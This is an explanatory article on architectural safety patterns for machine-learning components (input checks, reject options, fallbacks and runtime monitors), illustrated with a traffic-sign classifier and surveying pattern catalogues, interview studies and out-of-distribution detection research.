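# Input checks, reject options and fail-safe states: architectural patterns for safety around machine-learning components

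## Why a model is treated as an unreliable component

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of written rules. Engineers build such models into cars, aircraft, medical devices and chat services, and all these models sometimes give wrong answers. A safety pattern is a reusable arrangement of components that addresses a recurring safety problem. The patterns for machine learning mostly leave the model unchanged and add components around it. An input check examines the data before the model uses it. A reject option lets the system withhold a doubtful prediction. A fallback supplies a substitute for the prediction, or the whole system moves to a safe state, in which the risk is acceptable without the model.

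A car might set its speed using camera images of road signs. A classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, decides which sign an image shows. If it reads a 60 km/h sign as 80, the car drives 20 km/h too fast, and nothing in the output shows that the reading is wrong.

### Why some error remains

Conventional software starts from a specification that testers can check the program against. Nobody can write a specification in terms of pixels for "this image shows a 60 sign". Instead, the training data encode the requirements, as Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson put it in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019). But no one can collect an example of every possible input, so a specification made of data "will always be incomplete", according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). Dario, Chenevier and colleagues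 point out in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) that engineers mostly turn to machine learning because they cannot fully specify the task.

The National Academies list further sources of error. Fog, darkness and distance make images ambiguous. Training favours common cases at the expense of rare ones, and the people who label the images make mistakes. A model can also rely on a coincidental feature, as when one system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background.

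In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier on German traffic signs and tested it on images with added rain, darkness, motion blur, lens dirt and other defects, in combinations drawn from weather records and street locations. It misread 7.89% of the images. Because a car sees the same sign many times as it approaches, the researchers also took a majority vote over successive images. By the tenth image, the vote was still wrong for 3.69% of signs. If the errors had been independent, it would have been wrong for fewer than one sign in a thousand. They were not independent, because defects such as a dirty lens persist from one image to the next.

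An accuracy figure is a poor basis for a safety argument because models fail every time on particular kinds of input. By contrast, engineers can calculate the risk of a steel axle breaking because axles break more or less at random. The textbook chapter *Planning for Mistakes* gives the example of a train's obstacle detector that is right 99.99% of the time but consistently misses wheelchair users. It advises designers to treat the model as an unreliable component, any of whose predictions may be wrong, and to plan the rest of the system accordingly.

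### Fault, error and failure

Planning for wrong predictions requires words for what goes wrong where. The standard ones come from Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper that distilled more than two decades of committee work. A failure is an event: the service that a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause, actual or presumed, of an error. (Writers on machine learning usually say "error" for a wrong prediction, which in this vocabulary is a failure of the model.)

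If the sign classifier's training images included almost none from a dirty lens, the resulting weakness in the model is a fault, which can lie dormant for months. When mud hits the lens, the next image activates the fault. The wrong values that then spread through the network's internal layers are the error. The classifier fails when it outputs the wrong answer, "80".

A component's failure is a new fault in the system around it, and the chain from fault to failure starts again at that level. The car stores the "80" as the current limit, but the car itself fails only when it speeds. That may never happen, because a traffic jam can hold the car to 20, or another component may catch the wrong value first. The patterns are meant to provide such a component.

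### Safety is not reliability

Improving the classifier makes it more reliable, but does not necessarily make the system safer. Reliability concerns how often components fail, while safety concerns accidents, and Leveson (2003) argues in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* that a system can have either without the other. Her example is a pressure tank. Raising the pressure at which the tank bursts, relative to its working pressure, makes a rupture less likely, but often introduces new dangers of an explosion if the tank does rupture. *Safety*, a chapter of the same textbook as *Planning for Mistakes*, describes the alternative of fitting a valve that releases gas when the pressure gets too high. The tank can then have thinner, less reliable walls and still be the safer design.

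A more accurate classifier is like the thicker wall, and the patterns are like the valve. Higher accuracy does not limit the harm from the mistakes that remain. The analogy is imperfect because a thick wall makes the rare burst more violent, whereas a better classifier's remaining mistakes are no worse than before.

Accidents also happen when every component works. Leveson describes a chemical reactor in England whose control computer was programmed to respond to any plant fault by leaving all controls as they were and sounding an alarm. It did this when a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox. Catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water. The flow stayed low, the reactor overheated, and its contents escaped into the atmosphere. A fallback that seems cautious can therefore cause an accident, depending on what the rest of the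 system is doing when the fallback is triggered.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, raise a more basic objection to adding protective components. They rank redundancy and protection systems among the least effective and most costly ways to make a system safe, and would rather remove the hazard. Protective components add complexity and sometimes cause accidents themselves. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium fitted as an extra safety feature broke off, blocked the coolant and caused a partial meltdown.

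Designers should first remove hazards where they can. Driverless trains usually run on fenced-off track with doors along the platform edge, so their safety depends much less on obstacle detectors. Cars on public roads rarely have that option. A driver or a model has to read the road signs, and a model will misread some of them.

### Turning a wrong answer into a missing one

Some failures are easier for the surrounding system to handle than others. In an omission failure, a service "is asked for but never rendered" (ISO/IEC JTC1 SC22 WG23, 2017). In a content failure, the component delivers wrong information. The same working group notes that wrong values are troublesome because the receiver keeps computing with them, which spreads the consequences.

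The approach trades content failures for omissions. Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues state this most directly in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*. They add components that reject predictions likely to be wrong, rather than trying to make the classifier right more often. The car cannot tell a wrong "80" from a correct one, but it can detect a missing reading and respond by looking up the limit from its GPS position, alerting the driver, or slowing down and waiting for a closer view of the sign.

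This works only if the receiver is notified of the omission, because otherwise it may wait forever. A rejector (the part that decides whether to give or withhold a prediction) therefore has to return an explicit "no prediction" instead of returning nothing, which makes the failure a signalled one in the vocabulary of Avižienis and colleagues. They call a system fail-controlled if it fails only in the ways its specification allows, and only to an acceptable extent.

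How useful an omission is also depends on the application. Railway control systems already treat prolonged silence from a component as a malfunction, and rejections fit well there because the train can stop. Designers of an aircraft, which can't stop in flight, need to give it a way to keep flying without the prediction.

Rejecting predictions can reduce availability, which Avižienis and colleagues define as readiness for correct service. A rejector that withheld every wrong prediction and no correct ones would avoid this loss, but building one is about as hard as building a perfect classifier. Real rejectors also discard correct predictions. A component that rejects everything is never wrong, but it is useless. Coverage, the share of inputs for which the system gives a prediction, therefore matters alongside the share of wrong predictions that still get through. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine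 Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) calls the loss of availability the availability cost of a monitor.

Accepting only reliable detections can mean missing many signs. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) describes a sign reader for American roadworks that puts reliability first and tracks each sign over a window of images. In about 35 minutes of driving past 39 speed-limit signs, it never reported a wrong speed, though it once reported a sign wrongly. It found only 21 of the 39 signs (53.85%), which the developers attribute to unstable predictions in night-time rain and heavy fog.

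With so few signs, the absence of wrong speeds is weak evidence. Unlike a rejection, which signals that there is a sign the system could not read, a miss gives the car no information, so it may pass a 25 mph sign at 55 mph. Repetition helped, as the system read at least one sign by its first or second appearance in nine of ten driving clips.

### The three patterns at one road sign

The designers of the sign classifier must first state its operating domain, the conditions under which it is meant to work, such as a roadworthy car on German roads. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) suggests checking whether the car is inside this domain by comparing its GPS coordinates with a fixed boundary. A dirty lens makes the image poor but does not take the car outside the domain, because lenses get dirty on German roads too.

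An out-of-distribution input comes from a source or condition unlike the training data. The training data need not match the operating domain either. Dario and colleagues checked a public set of 12,212 training images for runway detection against the domain they had defined for a landing system, and only about 64% of the images fell inside it. Models also get some out-of-distribution inputs right and some familiar ones wrong.

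A classifier usually gives each prediction a confidence score between 0 and 1, which a rejector can compare with a threshold. In an example from Khokhar and colleagues, a prediction with a score of 0.91 passes thresholds of 0.7 and 0.9 but fails one of 0.99. The reliability of the score depends on calibration, the match between confidence scores and how often the model is right. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 91 in 100 predictions with a score of 0.91 are correct. Many neural networks are not well calibrated, and some give high scores to inputs far from anything in their training data.

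If mud covers part of the lens, the input check detects the blurred patch and blocks the image, so the classifier never runs on it. If the lens is clean but a branch hides half of a speed-limit sign, the image passes the input check. The classifier then gives 0.48 to "60" and 0.45 to "80", and the rejector withholds the prediction because the two scores are too close. The fallback keeps the car to the lower limit, 60.

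| Pattern | What it looks at | When it acts | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input check | The image, and other sensor data such as GPS position | Before the classifier runs | The image (as it was, repaired or flagged), or a block |
| Reject option | The classifier's scores or internal values | Once the classifier has processed the image, at least in part | The prediction, or an explicit "no prediction" |
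| Fallback | The notice that there is no usable prediction, and whatever else the car knows | After a block or a rejection | A substitute value or action, here a limit of 60 |

Groß and colleagues distinguish three sources of uncertainty: use of a model outside its intended scope, poor input quality, and the limits of the model itself. An input check can address the first two. The model's limits may not be visible in the image, so a rejector has to detect them from what the classifier computes.

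The split also matters for the assurance level, which is the rigour of development and evidence that a component's safety role requires. Nobody can yet produce the strongest kind of evidence for a large neural network, but Dario and colleagues note that engineers can verify and certify monitors such as a rule that compares GPS coordinates with a boundary. The classifier needs less proof if simple components carry the safety role, but only while those components stay simple. The National Academies warn that a check that depends on machine learning, such as a camera-based fog detector, will make errors of its own.

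The fallback in the example has weak points too. Choosing the lower of two candidates assumes that one of them is right, and if the half-hidden sign is a 30 sign, 60 is still too fast. The muddy image leaves no candidates, so the fallback needs another source, perhaps a map. Time is also short. Khokhar and colleagues think occasional rejections are acceptable in a sign reader, provided a correct reading arrives early enough for the car to react. The fallback also starts only if another component triggers it. If the classifier reads a sharp, clean image of a 60 sign as "80" with a score of 0.97, the input check and the rejector both let it through, so the fallback doesn't start and the car speeds up.

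## The pattern catalogues and the evidence behind them

Engineers have described the input check, the reject option and the fallback many times, often under other names. Researchers have gathered such descriptions into pattern catalogues, which are published collections whose entries share a common format. The format comes from a 1994 book by Gamma and three co-authors, who borrowed the idea of patterns from the architecture of buildings. An entry has at least a name, a problem, a solution and the good and bad consequences of using it. Fuller entries also list known uses, which are existing systems that contain the pattern.

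*Design Patterns for AI-based Systems* (Heiland, Hauser and Bogner, 2023) defines a pattern as "a proven and established solution to a recurring design problem". For patterns that guard against a model's mistakes, the catalogues offer much less proof than this definition suggests.

### Where the patterns come from

Most of these patterns existed before they were applied to machine learning. In fault-tolerant software, an acceptance test checks a program's result before the rest of the system uses it. If the result fails the test, a recovery block passes the same input to a second program, then perhaps a third. A watchdog raises an alarm when a computation takes much more or less time than usual. In an N-version system, several different programs each compute an answer, and the system chooses one by vote.

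Myllyaho, Raatikainen and colleagues (2021), in *On Misbehaviour and Fault Tolerance in Machine Learning Systems*, adapted all four to machine learning by replacing the programs with models. A conventional program usually blocks a value because it is wrong, whereas a check on a model may block a correct value because it was too rare in the training data for anyone to trust the model's answer.

Aircraft design is the other main origin of these patterns. When software entered aircraft, engineers adapted protection schemes they had developed for hardware. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) lists five patterns from ARP 4754, a 1996 recommended practice for developing civil aircraft, including one that pairs the active function with a monitor and one that pairs it with a backup. Regulators' guidance adds eleven principles of fail-safe design,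 such as redundancy and warnings, and suggests that a design will usually need at least two of them. Fenn and colleagues note that much of the knowledge about choosing an architecture is missing from the standards and held only by practitioners and the standards' writers.

In *Designing Safety Critical Software Systems to Manage Inherent Uncertainty*, Serban argues that machine learning needs new or adapted patterns, and gives nine reasons. Two directly concern the patterns above. An acceptance test often checks whether a number lies in a permitted range, but an object recogniser outputs probabilities over a huge set of possible objects, and no range applies to those. Voting needs versions that fail differently, but in object recognition only neural networks are accurate enough, and they share weaknesses.

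The point about ranges does not hold for models that output a quantity. Myllyaho and colleagues cite an electric vehicle whose software caps speed and steering angle, whatever the learned controller outputs.

Serban's paper, whose latest references date from 2018, sketches three directions for new patterns but does not develop any of them into a finished pattern. The first is to make other components fully responsible for safety. The second is to make the model partly responsible and have the system reject outputs that are doubtful or impossible. For example, a drone could use its altimeter to rule out a bird at an altitude where no birds fly. The third is to choose a less powerful algorithm whose safety designers can verify.

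### One pattern, several names

Each field coined its own terms, so a search for one name will miss much of the literature. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of estimating battery charge, pairs a learned estimator with a simpler monitor and calls this "actuator/monitor". *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) adds a backup that takes over when the monitor flags the neural network as untrustworthy, which amounts to runtime assurance. SE-ML's *Apply Layered Guardrails to ML System Behaviour*, an entry in an online catalogue of engineering practices, mostly uses "guardrail".

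| Pattern | Other names |
|---|---|
| Input check | Myllyaho and colleagues: input checker; SE-ML: input guardrail; Fenn and colleagues: input assurance |
| Reject option | Serban: partial rejection of safety responsibility; Khokhar and colleagues: fail-controlled classifier |
| Output monitor | Myllyaho and colleagues: output checker, acceptance test; Fenn and colleagues: active-monitor parallel design; *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*: actuator/monitor, safety envelope, safety cage; Heiland and colleagues: rule-based safeguard |
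| Fallback | Myllyaho and colleagues: fall-over option, recovery block; Fenn and colleagues: backup parallel design |
| Runtime assurance | *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*: Simplex architecture |

The matches are approximate. The monitor in the aircraft pattern, for instance, may look at the inputs as well as the output.

### The main collections

Washizaki, Khomh and colleagues made the first systematic collection of patterns. According to Heiland and colleagues, Washizaki's team searched academic and practitioner literature in August 2019, extracted 33 patterns from 38 sources and kept 15 after quality checks. *Software Engineering Patterns for Machine Learning Applications (SEP4MLA)* (Washizaki, Khomh and colleagues, 2020) lists the 15, most of which concern matters such as data storage, version control and the division of work between machines. Only the rule-based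 safeguard is meant to limit the effects of wrong predictions.

The group also surveyed practitioners. Washizaki's *SQuaRE Matters* reports that 52 of more than 300 participants in a July 2020 online seminar on these patterns answered a questionnaire. The later *Software Engineering Design Patterns for Machine Learning Applications* (Washizaki, Khomh and colleagues, 2022) drew on 118 practitioners, according to Heiland and colleagues. Of these, 31% solved design problems ad hoc and did not consciously use patterns. The surveys covered perception and use, so they cannot show whether systems with the patterns failed less often. Washizaki also concludes that existing patterns address reliability well, but bases this on reading the pattern descriptions for relevant passages and keywords.

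Heiland and colleagues repeated the search more broadly. Their queries returned 2,961 items, of which 29 qualified, and they found another 22 by following citations. They drew 70 patterns from these 51 sources (35 academic, 16 from practitioners). A pattern needed only a name, a motivation and a solution to be included. Forty-two of the patterns appear in only one source, and another nine appear in two.

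Nine of the patterns concern security and safety. The researchers classed all nine as new to AI, but acknowledge that stricter sorting could have left fewer new patterns. The novelty of the rule-based safeguard is doubtful because it closely resembles the acceptance test. The category also misses some relevant patterns. For example, "Two-Phase Predictions" is filed under deployment, but it runs a small model on a phone as a fallback for when the connection to a large cloud model drops.

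Counting mentions is also risky when names are ambiguous. In Washizaki and colleagues' list, a "Deployable Canary Model" is an explainable model that runs alongside the main one so that engineers can compare the two models' predictions, which makes it a kind of output monitor. Heiland and colleagues cite the same group for "Deploy Canary Model", but describe a way to release software in which a new model receives a few requests before it replaces the old one.

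In their master's thesis, *The Impact of Design Patterns on Quality Attributes in ML-Enabled Systems*, Eriksson and Olausson (2024) used a different standard, accepting a pattern only if it appeared in at least two published architecture diagrams. They also asked ten experts how the patterns affect a system's qualities. None of their 14 patterns is called an input check, a reject option or a fallback, and the nearest is "Expert Validation".

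Newer catalogues include *Architecting Agentic Communities using Design Patterns* (2026), which has 46 patterns, and *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026), both for agents built on language models.

### The entry for rule-based safeguards

The rule-based safeguard is among the most frequently mentioned patterns in Heiland and colleagues' catalogue. They argue that nobody can guarantee a model's predictions, so a system should not use them directly for safety functions. Instead, a deterministic, rule-based mechanism should decide what to do with each prediction. They list less risk of harm from wrong predictions as the benefit and "a more complex architecture" as the drawback, but give no examples of the pattern.

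Five sources support the entry, which is many for this catalogue, but Washizaki co-authored all of them. The group's write-up names one source for the pattern, a 2018 paper by Kläs and Vollmer. The five sources are therefore mostly the same group repeating one idea.

Washizaki and colleagues give two examples, but both are scenarios rather than deployments. In one, the sign-reading car consults GPS or slows down. In the other, a health app adapts to its user so gradually that it comes to treat a worsening condition as normal, until a rule based on general medical knowledge stops it. Washizaki and colleagues cite real deployments at Facebook and Google for the other two patterns in the paper, so they evidently report deployments when they know of them.

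Their write-up explains the limits more fully than the catalogue entry does. The model has to supply information about its own uncertainty that "can justifiably be trusted", which many neural networks cannot do. The safeguard also works only against problems that somebody has anticipated well enough to write a rule for. It would catch the confident misreading of a sharp 60 sign only if a rule compared readings with, say, a map.

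Neither account mentions the loss of availability. Both also omit a condition given in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, that the monitor must be able to intervene in every failure mode of the complex component. Otherwise some of the safety requirements still apply to the complex component, and the designers have to show that it meets them.

### Five architects

In October 2020, Myllyaho and colleagues interviewed five software architects who build such systems, for about two hours each. All five worked for Finnish companies with international operations, and the researchers found them through existing contacts between the university and industry. The architects had five to 20 years of experience with machine learning, in fields such as media, banking, telecommunications and cars.

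The interviews began with open questions about what goes wrong and what the architects do about it. The researchers then showed diagrams of candidate patterns and asked whether each one made sense, whether the architect had used it and whether it could be useful. This order makes the unprompted answers more credible. All five architects brought up monitoring the distribution of inputs over time, which was not on the researchers' list.

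Five interviews can show that a practice exists and why experienced people like or dislike it, but they are poor evidence of how common it is. Even if the five had been a random sample of architects and had all agreed, the share of all architects who agree could still be as low as about 55%, at 95% confidence. The researchers stopped at five because the last interviews added no significant new insights, but they acknowledge that people with similar backgrounds may share the same views.

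The interviews also cannot show that a pattern prevents failures, because the projects are confidential and the evidence for each pattern is the architect's judgement. The architects used medical devices to illustrate high stakes, but none listed medicine or aviation among their fields. They also reported that developers can intimidate customers by raising fault tolerance early in a project, which may be one reason documented deployments are scarce.

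Professional opinion of this kind also supports other recommendations. SE-ML's entry on guardrails points readers to *Hierarchical Fallback Architecture for High Risk Online Machine Learning Inference* (2025), which cites studies with professionals in support of fallback models.

### What proof would require

In one sense, a pattern is proven if engineers keep using it. Under pattern writers' "Rule of Three", a solution should have appeared in three working systems before it counts as a pattern. Heiland and colleagues concede that some of their 70 patterns may not be true patterns yet. The rule-based safeguard has five mentions, but none of them documents an actual use.

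Perera, Piyumal and colleagues (2026), in *A Methodology for Investigating AI Patterns Prevalence in Software Repositories*, looked for AI patterns in code. They grouped 769 candidate patterns from 44 sources into 14 classes, then trained a classifier to find the classes in 100 open-source projects. Only eight of the 412 code samples they labelled by hand belonged to the class for reliability, explainability and robustness. This doesn't show how common the class is, because eight samples are too few and the researchers mostly labelled samples that were hard for the classifier. Software for cars and medical devices is also seldom public, so a study of open-source projects misses most of it.

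Frequent use would still not show that a pattern works. That requires running a system with and without the pattern and counting both the failures it prevents and the correct predictions it discards. Such experiments exist, mostly outside the catalogues. The Simplex study tested its monitor and backup on a rover and a rotating pendulum, and the backup prevented faults caused by the neural network. Dario and colleagues tested three kinds of monitor for a vision-based landing system and found that each caught different threats, but that adding them left availability too low for safety-critical use. The results are hard to generalise because a pendulum's state, unlike a runway image, can be described by a few measurable quantities.

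Stummer (2026), in *Ontology-Aware Design Patterns for Clinical AI Systems*, is unusually frank in calling seven proposed patterns "hypotheses about architectural structure, not proven solutions". Nobody has yet built them into a production system. Stummer points out that the 1994 book also appeared before anyone had systematically tested its patterns, and was valuable because it named problems that programmers recognised. This is a fair argument for using a catalogue as a vocabulary, but a certification authority needs to know which failures a pattern covers and how strong the evidence is.

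Fenn and colleagues therefore call for a catalogue organised by properties such as safety, with templates for the accompanying safety arguments and a method for assessing proposed patterns. The existing literature makes such a catalogue difficult to build. Heiland and colleagues considered sorting their patterns by the quality each one improves, but gave up because most descriptions did not specify that quality.

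*SafeDSE* (2026) comes closer, though it covers dataflow programs in general, not just machine learning. For each of nine patterns, its catalogue gives the components to add, where they must run, which classes of fault they cover and which safety integrity levels they suit, on a scale up to 4. A main function paired with a checker suits levels 1 to 2, and voting among three versions suits levels 3 to 4. Designers cannot apply those ratings directly to neural networks, because voting helps only if the versions fail on different inputs, and Serban objects that neural networks tend to fail on the same ones.

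## Input checking

The term "input check" covers four very different components that sit in front of the model. The simplest applies fixed rules, for example that a value must be a number between 0 and 3. A novelty check scores how unlike the training data a single input is. A distribution observer tracks how the inputs as a whole change over time. The fourth looks for inputs that somebody has manipulated to make the model fail. Each lets through inputs that another might stop.

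### Fixed rules

A schema is a written description of valid data that lists the fields in a record, their types and the values they may take. A schema check compares every incoming record with this description. For their runway detector, Dario and colleagues used six numbers that place an aircraft inside a normal landing approach. In operation, sensors such as GPS would supply the aircraft's position, and inertial sensors the angles at which it is tilted or turned.

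| Field | Permitted range | Example record |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the runway, along the track | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles | 2.0 |
| Vertical path angle | −3.8° to −2.2° | −3.0° |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° | 1.5° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° | 3° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° | −4° |
| Yaw | −10° to 10° | 2° |

A full schema check on such a record starts by confirming that all six fields are present. This must come first because software that silently replaces a missing roll with 0 would produce a valid-looking value. The check then confirms that every value is a number, which blocks a pitch that arrives as text. Finally, it compares each number with its limits. The example record passes, but it would fail if its pitch were 2°.

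The check also accepts wrong values that fall within its limits. If a faulty interface sends the distance in kilometres instead of nautical miles, the check blocks the 3.7 sent at 2 nautical miles but accepts the 1.85 sent at 1 nautical mile. The aircraft is then much closer to the runway than the accepted value indicates.

Rules about position also do not check the image itself. Dario and colleagues' operating domain requires clear daylight without fog, but their images came with no weather records, so the monitor could not enforce this requirement. When they added fog, blur and noise to test images, the position and angles stayed the same, so no rule about those numbers could detect the damage.

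*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) explains that writing rules for the image itself is much harder. A factory robot can stop whenever its laser detects an obstacle within braking distance. A car has to stop for a pedestrian but may only need to slow slightly for a moving vehicle, and a simple laser signal does not distinguish the two. The camera image shows the difference, but a rule about pixels cannot capture it, as with the 60 sign.

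The architects Myllyaho and colleagues interviewed considered hard limits an efficient way to keep out broken data that takes few resources. A system can also use limits to repair an input. For example, a bank that does not know how its model behaves for customers with exceptionally high incomes can replace such an income with a lower one that is still "high enough" and that the model is known to handle.

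The same architects warned against using too many limits. A limit may rest on a wrong assumption, and it may block valid inputs after the model or data changes. Python, the language of many machine-learning projects, determines a value's type only at run time, so developers may corrupt inputs they think they are limiting. The architects presented these as risks, not as incidents they had seen. According to the interview results, input checkers were rare in practice, but the paper's conclusion lists input checking among the most used designs.

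### Scoring a single input

A novelty check summarises the training data statistically and flags inputs that lie far from them, so it does not need a separate rule for each kind of bad input. Dario and colleagues built a simple one from four image properties: brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. They modelled how each property varies across the training images and marked off the most extreme values, for example the outermost 1%. The check flags an image if any property falls in its extreme range. If each range contains 1% of normal images, the check flags up to 4% of them.

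Checking one property at a time misses strange combinations of ordinary values. A distance-based score can catch these. Suppose that brighter training images also tend to have more edges, with a correlation of 0.8. For a new image, let *a* be the number of standard deviations by which its brightness differs from the training average, and *b* the same for its edges. The Mahalanobis distance *d*, which takes the correlation into account, is then given by

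*d*² = (*a*² − 2 × 0.8 × *a* × *b* + *b*²) / (1 − 0.8²)

A sunny image might be brighter and have more edges than average, with *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 1.5. Its score is (2.25 − 3.6 + 2.25) / 0.36 = 2.5. A foggy image might be just as bright but have fewer edges than average, with *a* = 1.5 and *b* = −1.5. Its score is (2.25 + 3.6 + 2.25) / 0.36 = 22.5. Neither image is extreme on either property, so separate limits would pass both.

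The engineers still have to choose a threshold. A threshold of 6 passes the sunny image and flags the foggy one, but it also flags about 5% of normal images if the two properties follow a bell curve.

In ordinary light, this check accepts a sign of a type that was missing from the training data, because the sign's brightness and edges are ordinary. Ferreira and colleagues conclude more generally that simple image statistics detect sensor defects and changes in light or weather well, but miss new classes of object and unusual scenes.

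Checks that compare the content of images usually rely on a neural network. One approach is to train a separate network to compress each training image into a few numbers and rebuild the image from them. If the network rebuilds a new image badly, the image is probably unlike the training data. Ferreira and colleagues consider this approach more likely to detect unusual content, but warn that the separate network may have learned different features from the model it protects.

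Another approach applies the Mahalanobis distance to the classifier's features, the numbers it computes internally just before choosing a class. It finds the average features of each class in the training data and scores a new input by its distance to the nearest average. This check acts only after the classifier has processed most of the image, so it is part of a reject option rather than an input check. Another reason Dario and colleagues separate the two is that an anomaly in the features may come from an unusual input or from a model that has misinterpreted an ordinary one. Most research on out-of-distribution detection tests both kinds of check together.

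### Most alarms are false when novelty is rare

Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is novel, and a check catches 95% of novel inputs and wrongly flags 5% of normal ones. Of 100,000 inputs, 100 are novel, and the check flags 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 normal inputs. Fewer than 2% of its 5,090 flags are correct. For half of them to be correct, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.1% while still catching 95% of novel inputs.

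Developers can measure a novelty check's false-alarm rate by running it on normal data. They cannot establish what share of real novel inputs it would catch because, as *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) explains, nobody has a representative sample of everything a model was not built for. Tests can still compare novelty checks with one another.

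The effect of a simple rule is easier to estimate. The same paper gives the example of a model intended for use in Germany. If half of out-of-scope uses happen because the car has left the country, and a location check detects 99% of those, the check catches 49.5% of all out-of-scope uses. The result still depends on an estimate of how often cars cross the border, but engineers can base that estimate on data and expert opinion.

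The 95% catch rate in the example is generous. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, used 14 image classifiers to test methods that treat uncertain classifier output as a sign of novelty. With thresholds accepting 95% of familiar images, the methods missed more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. At that rate, the check in the example would flag fewer than 40 of the 100 novel inputs, along with the same 4,995 normal ones.

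False alarms reduce availability if the system blocks flagged inputs, but do little harm if it only saves copies for later. Only one of the five architects in Myllyaho and colleagues' study had used novelty checks. That architect found them extremely useful, mainly because novel inputs show where training data are lacking and can themselves become training data. The others were curious but expected novel inputs to be hard to recognise.

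### Watching the inputs over time

A rise in the number of flags is more informative than any single flag. If a check normally flags about 5,000 inputs in 100,000 but flags 7,000 one week, something has probably changed. A distribution observer looks for such changes directly in the inputs by comparing statistics of each new batch, such as the mean and standard deviation, with stored statistics of the training data or earlier inputs.

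Suppose a camera's images have an average brightness of 50 on a scale of 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 10. If the images vary independently, the average of a batch of 400 stays between 49 and 51 about 95% of the time. A batch average of 53 is therefore a clear sign of change, although a single image with a brightness of 53 is unremarkable. In practice, successive images from one drive resemble each other, so the averages vary more and the limits must be wider.

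An observer cannot stop a single bad input, because one completely black image lowers the batch average by only 0.125. Even if the observer reacted, the classifier would usually have processed the image before the batch was complete.

Observers protect against gradual decay, which novelty checks can miss when the mix of inputs shifts but each input remains familiar. For example, a recommendation service trained mostly on younger users may gain many older ones. One architect told Myllyaho and colleagues that "prediction models predict the past". The five architects all brought up the use of observers, though some may never have built one. They saw a shift as a warning that the model may need retraining or that a data source has broken.

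An observer also misses cases where the correct answer changes but the inputs look the same, as when a bank's customers keep the same incomes but become less able to repay their loans. Sometimes developers cannot use an observer at all, for example when the model runs on a customer's own device and the data never reaches them.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

Novelty checks improve safety only to the extent that unfamiliar inputs lead to wrong predictions. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested this premise in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. In one example, they brightened photographs for a classifier with ten classes. Its accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. This decline is gradual and doesn't show where the photographs become out-of-distribution. A check that blocked every image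 at a factor of 2 would discard about four correct predictions for each wrong one it stopped.

The main experiment simulated a perfect novelty detector by giving it the true source of every image. It paired each of three familiar datasets with nine unfamiliar ones and used two classifiers for each pair. The detector did best when the unfamiliar images showed entirely new classes, because every prediction on such an image is wrong. Even then, it missed more than 7% of the classifiers' errors in most experiments, because the classifiers also made mistakes on familiar images. When the unfamiliar images were distorted or manipulated versions of familiar ones, the detector missed more errors and also discarded many correct predictions.

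Real systems may do worse, because unfamiliar inputs made up a large part of these test sets. In the earlier example of 100,000 inputs, if the classifier gets all 100 novel inputs wrong along with 1% of the familiar ones, it makes 1,099 errors. A perfect novelty check would prevent 100 of them, or about 9%.

A model's accuracy also depends on the kind of unfamiliar input it receives. *OODBench* (2026) tests models that answer questions about images. GPT-4o, now an old model, answered 86.7% of questions correctly on familiar images, 74.9% on one unfamiliar set and 58.9% on a harder one. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so the model did little better than chance on the harder set. Blocking the first unfamiliar set would discard about three correct answers for each wrong one.

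Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge a monitor by the wrong predictions it catches, whatever the source of the input. They also modified a monitor that draws a boundary around the classifier's features for the training images, leaving out the images that the classifier got wrong. This raised the share of errors the monitor caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in the share of its rejections that were justified.

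Some errors cannot be detected from the input. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes how an image can look valid and lead to a confident output even though the model's internal representation lacks the features it normally relies on. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, which certifies aircraft, distinguishes between monitoring the input, the output and the internal representation. The paper proposes monitoring the internal representation and discarding the prediction when those features are absent.

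### The survey of perception monitors

Ferreira and colleagues' survey covers monitors for models that interpret sensor data in machines such as cars and drones. It sorts the inputs that lead to wrong predictions into several types, some of which an input check can detect much better than others.

| Type of threat | Example | Prospects for an input check |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution error | An ordinary street scene that the model misreads | Very poor, as the input is not unusual |
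| Novelty | A dog on the road, when the model has no class for dogs | Poor with simple image statistics |
| Covariate shift | Fog, darkness or a faulty sensor | Good, even with simple image statistics |
| Semantic shift | An overturned truck, or winter clothes when the training images show summer | Poor with simple statistics, better with image reconstruction |
| Adversarial input | Road markings that somebody has altered to mislead the model | Poor, as attackers are likely to fool a general-purpose check |

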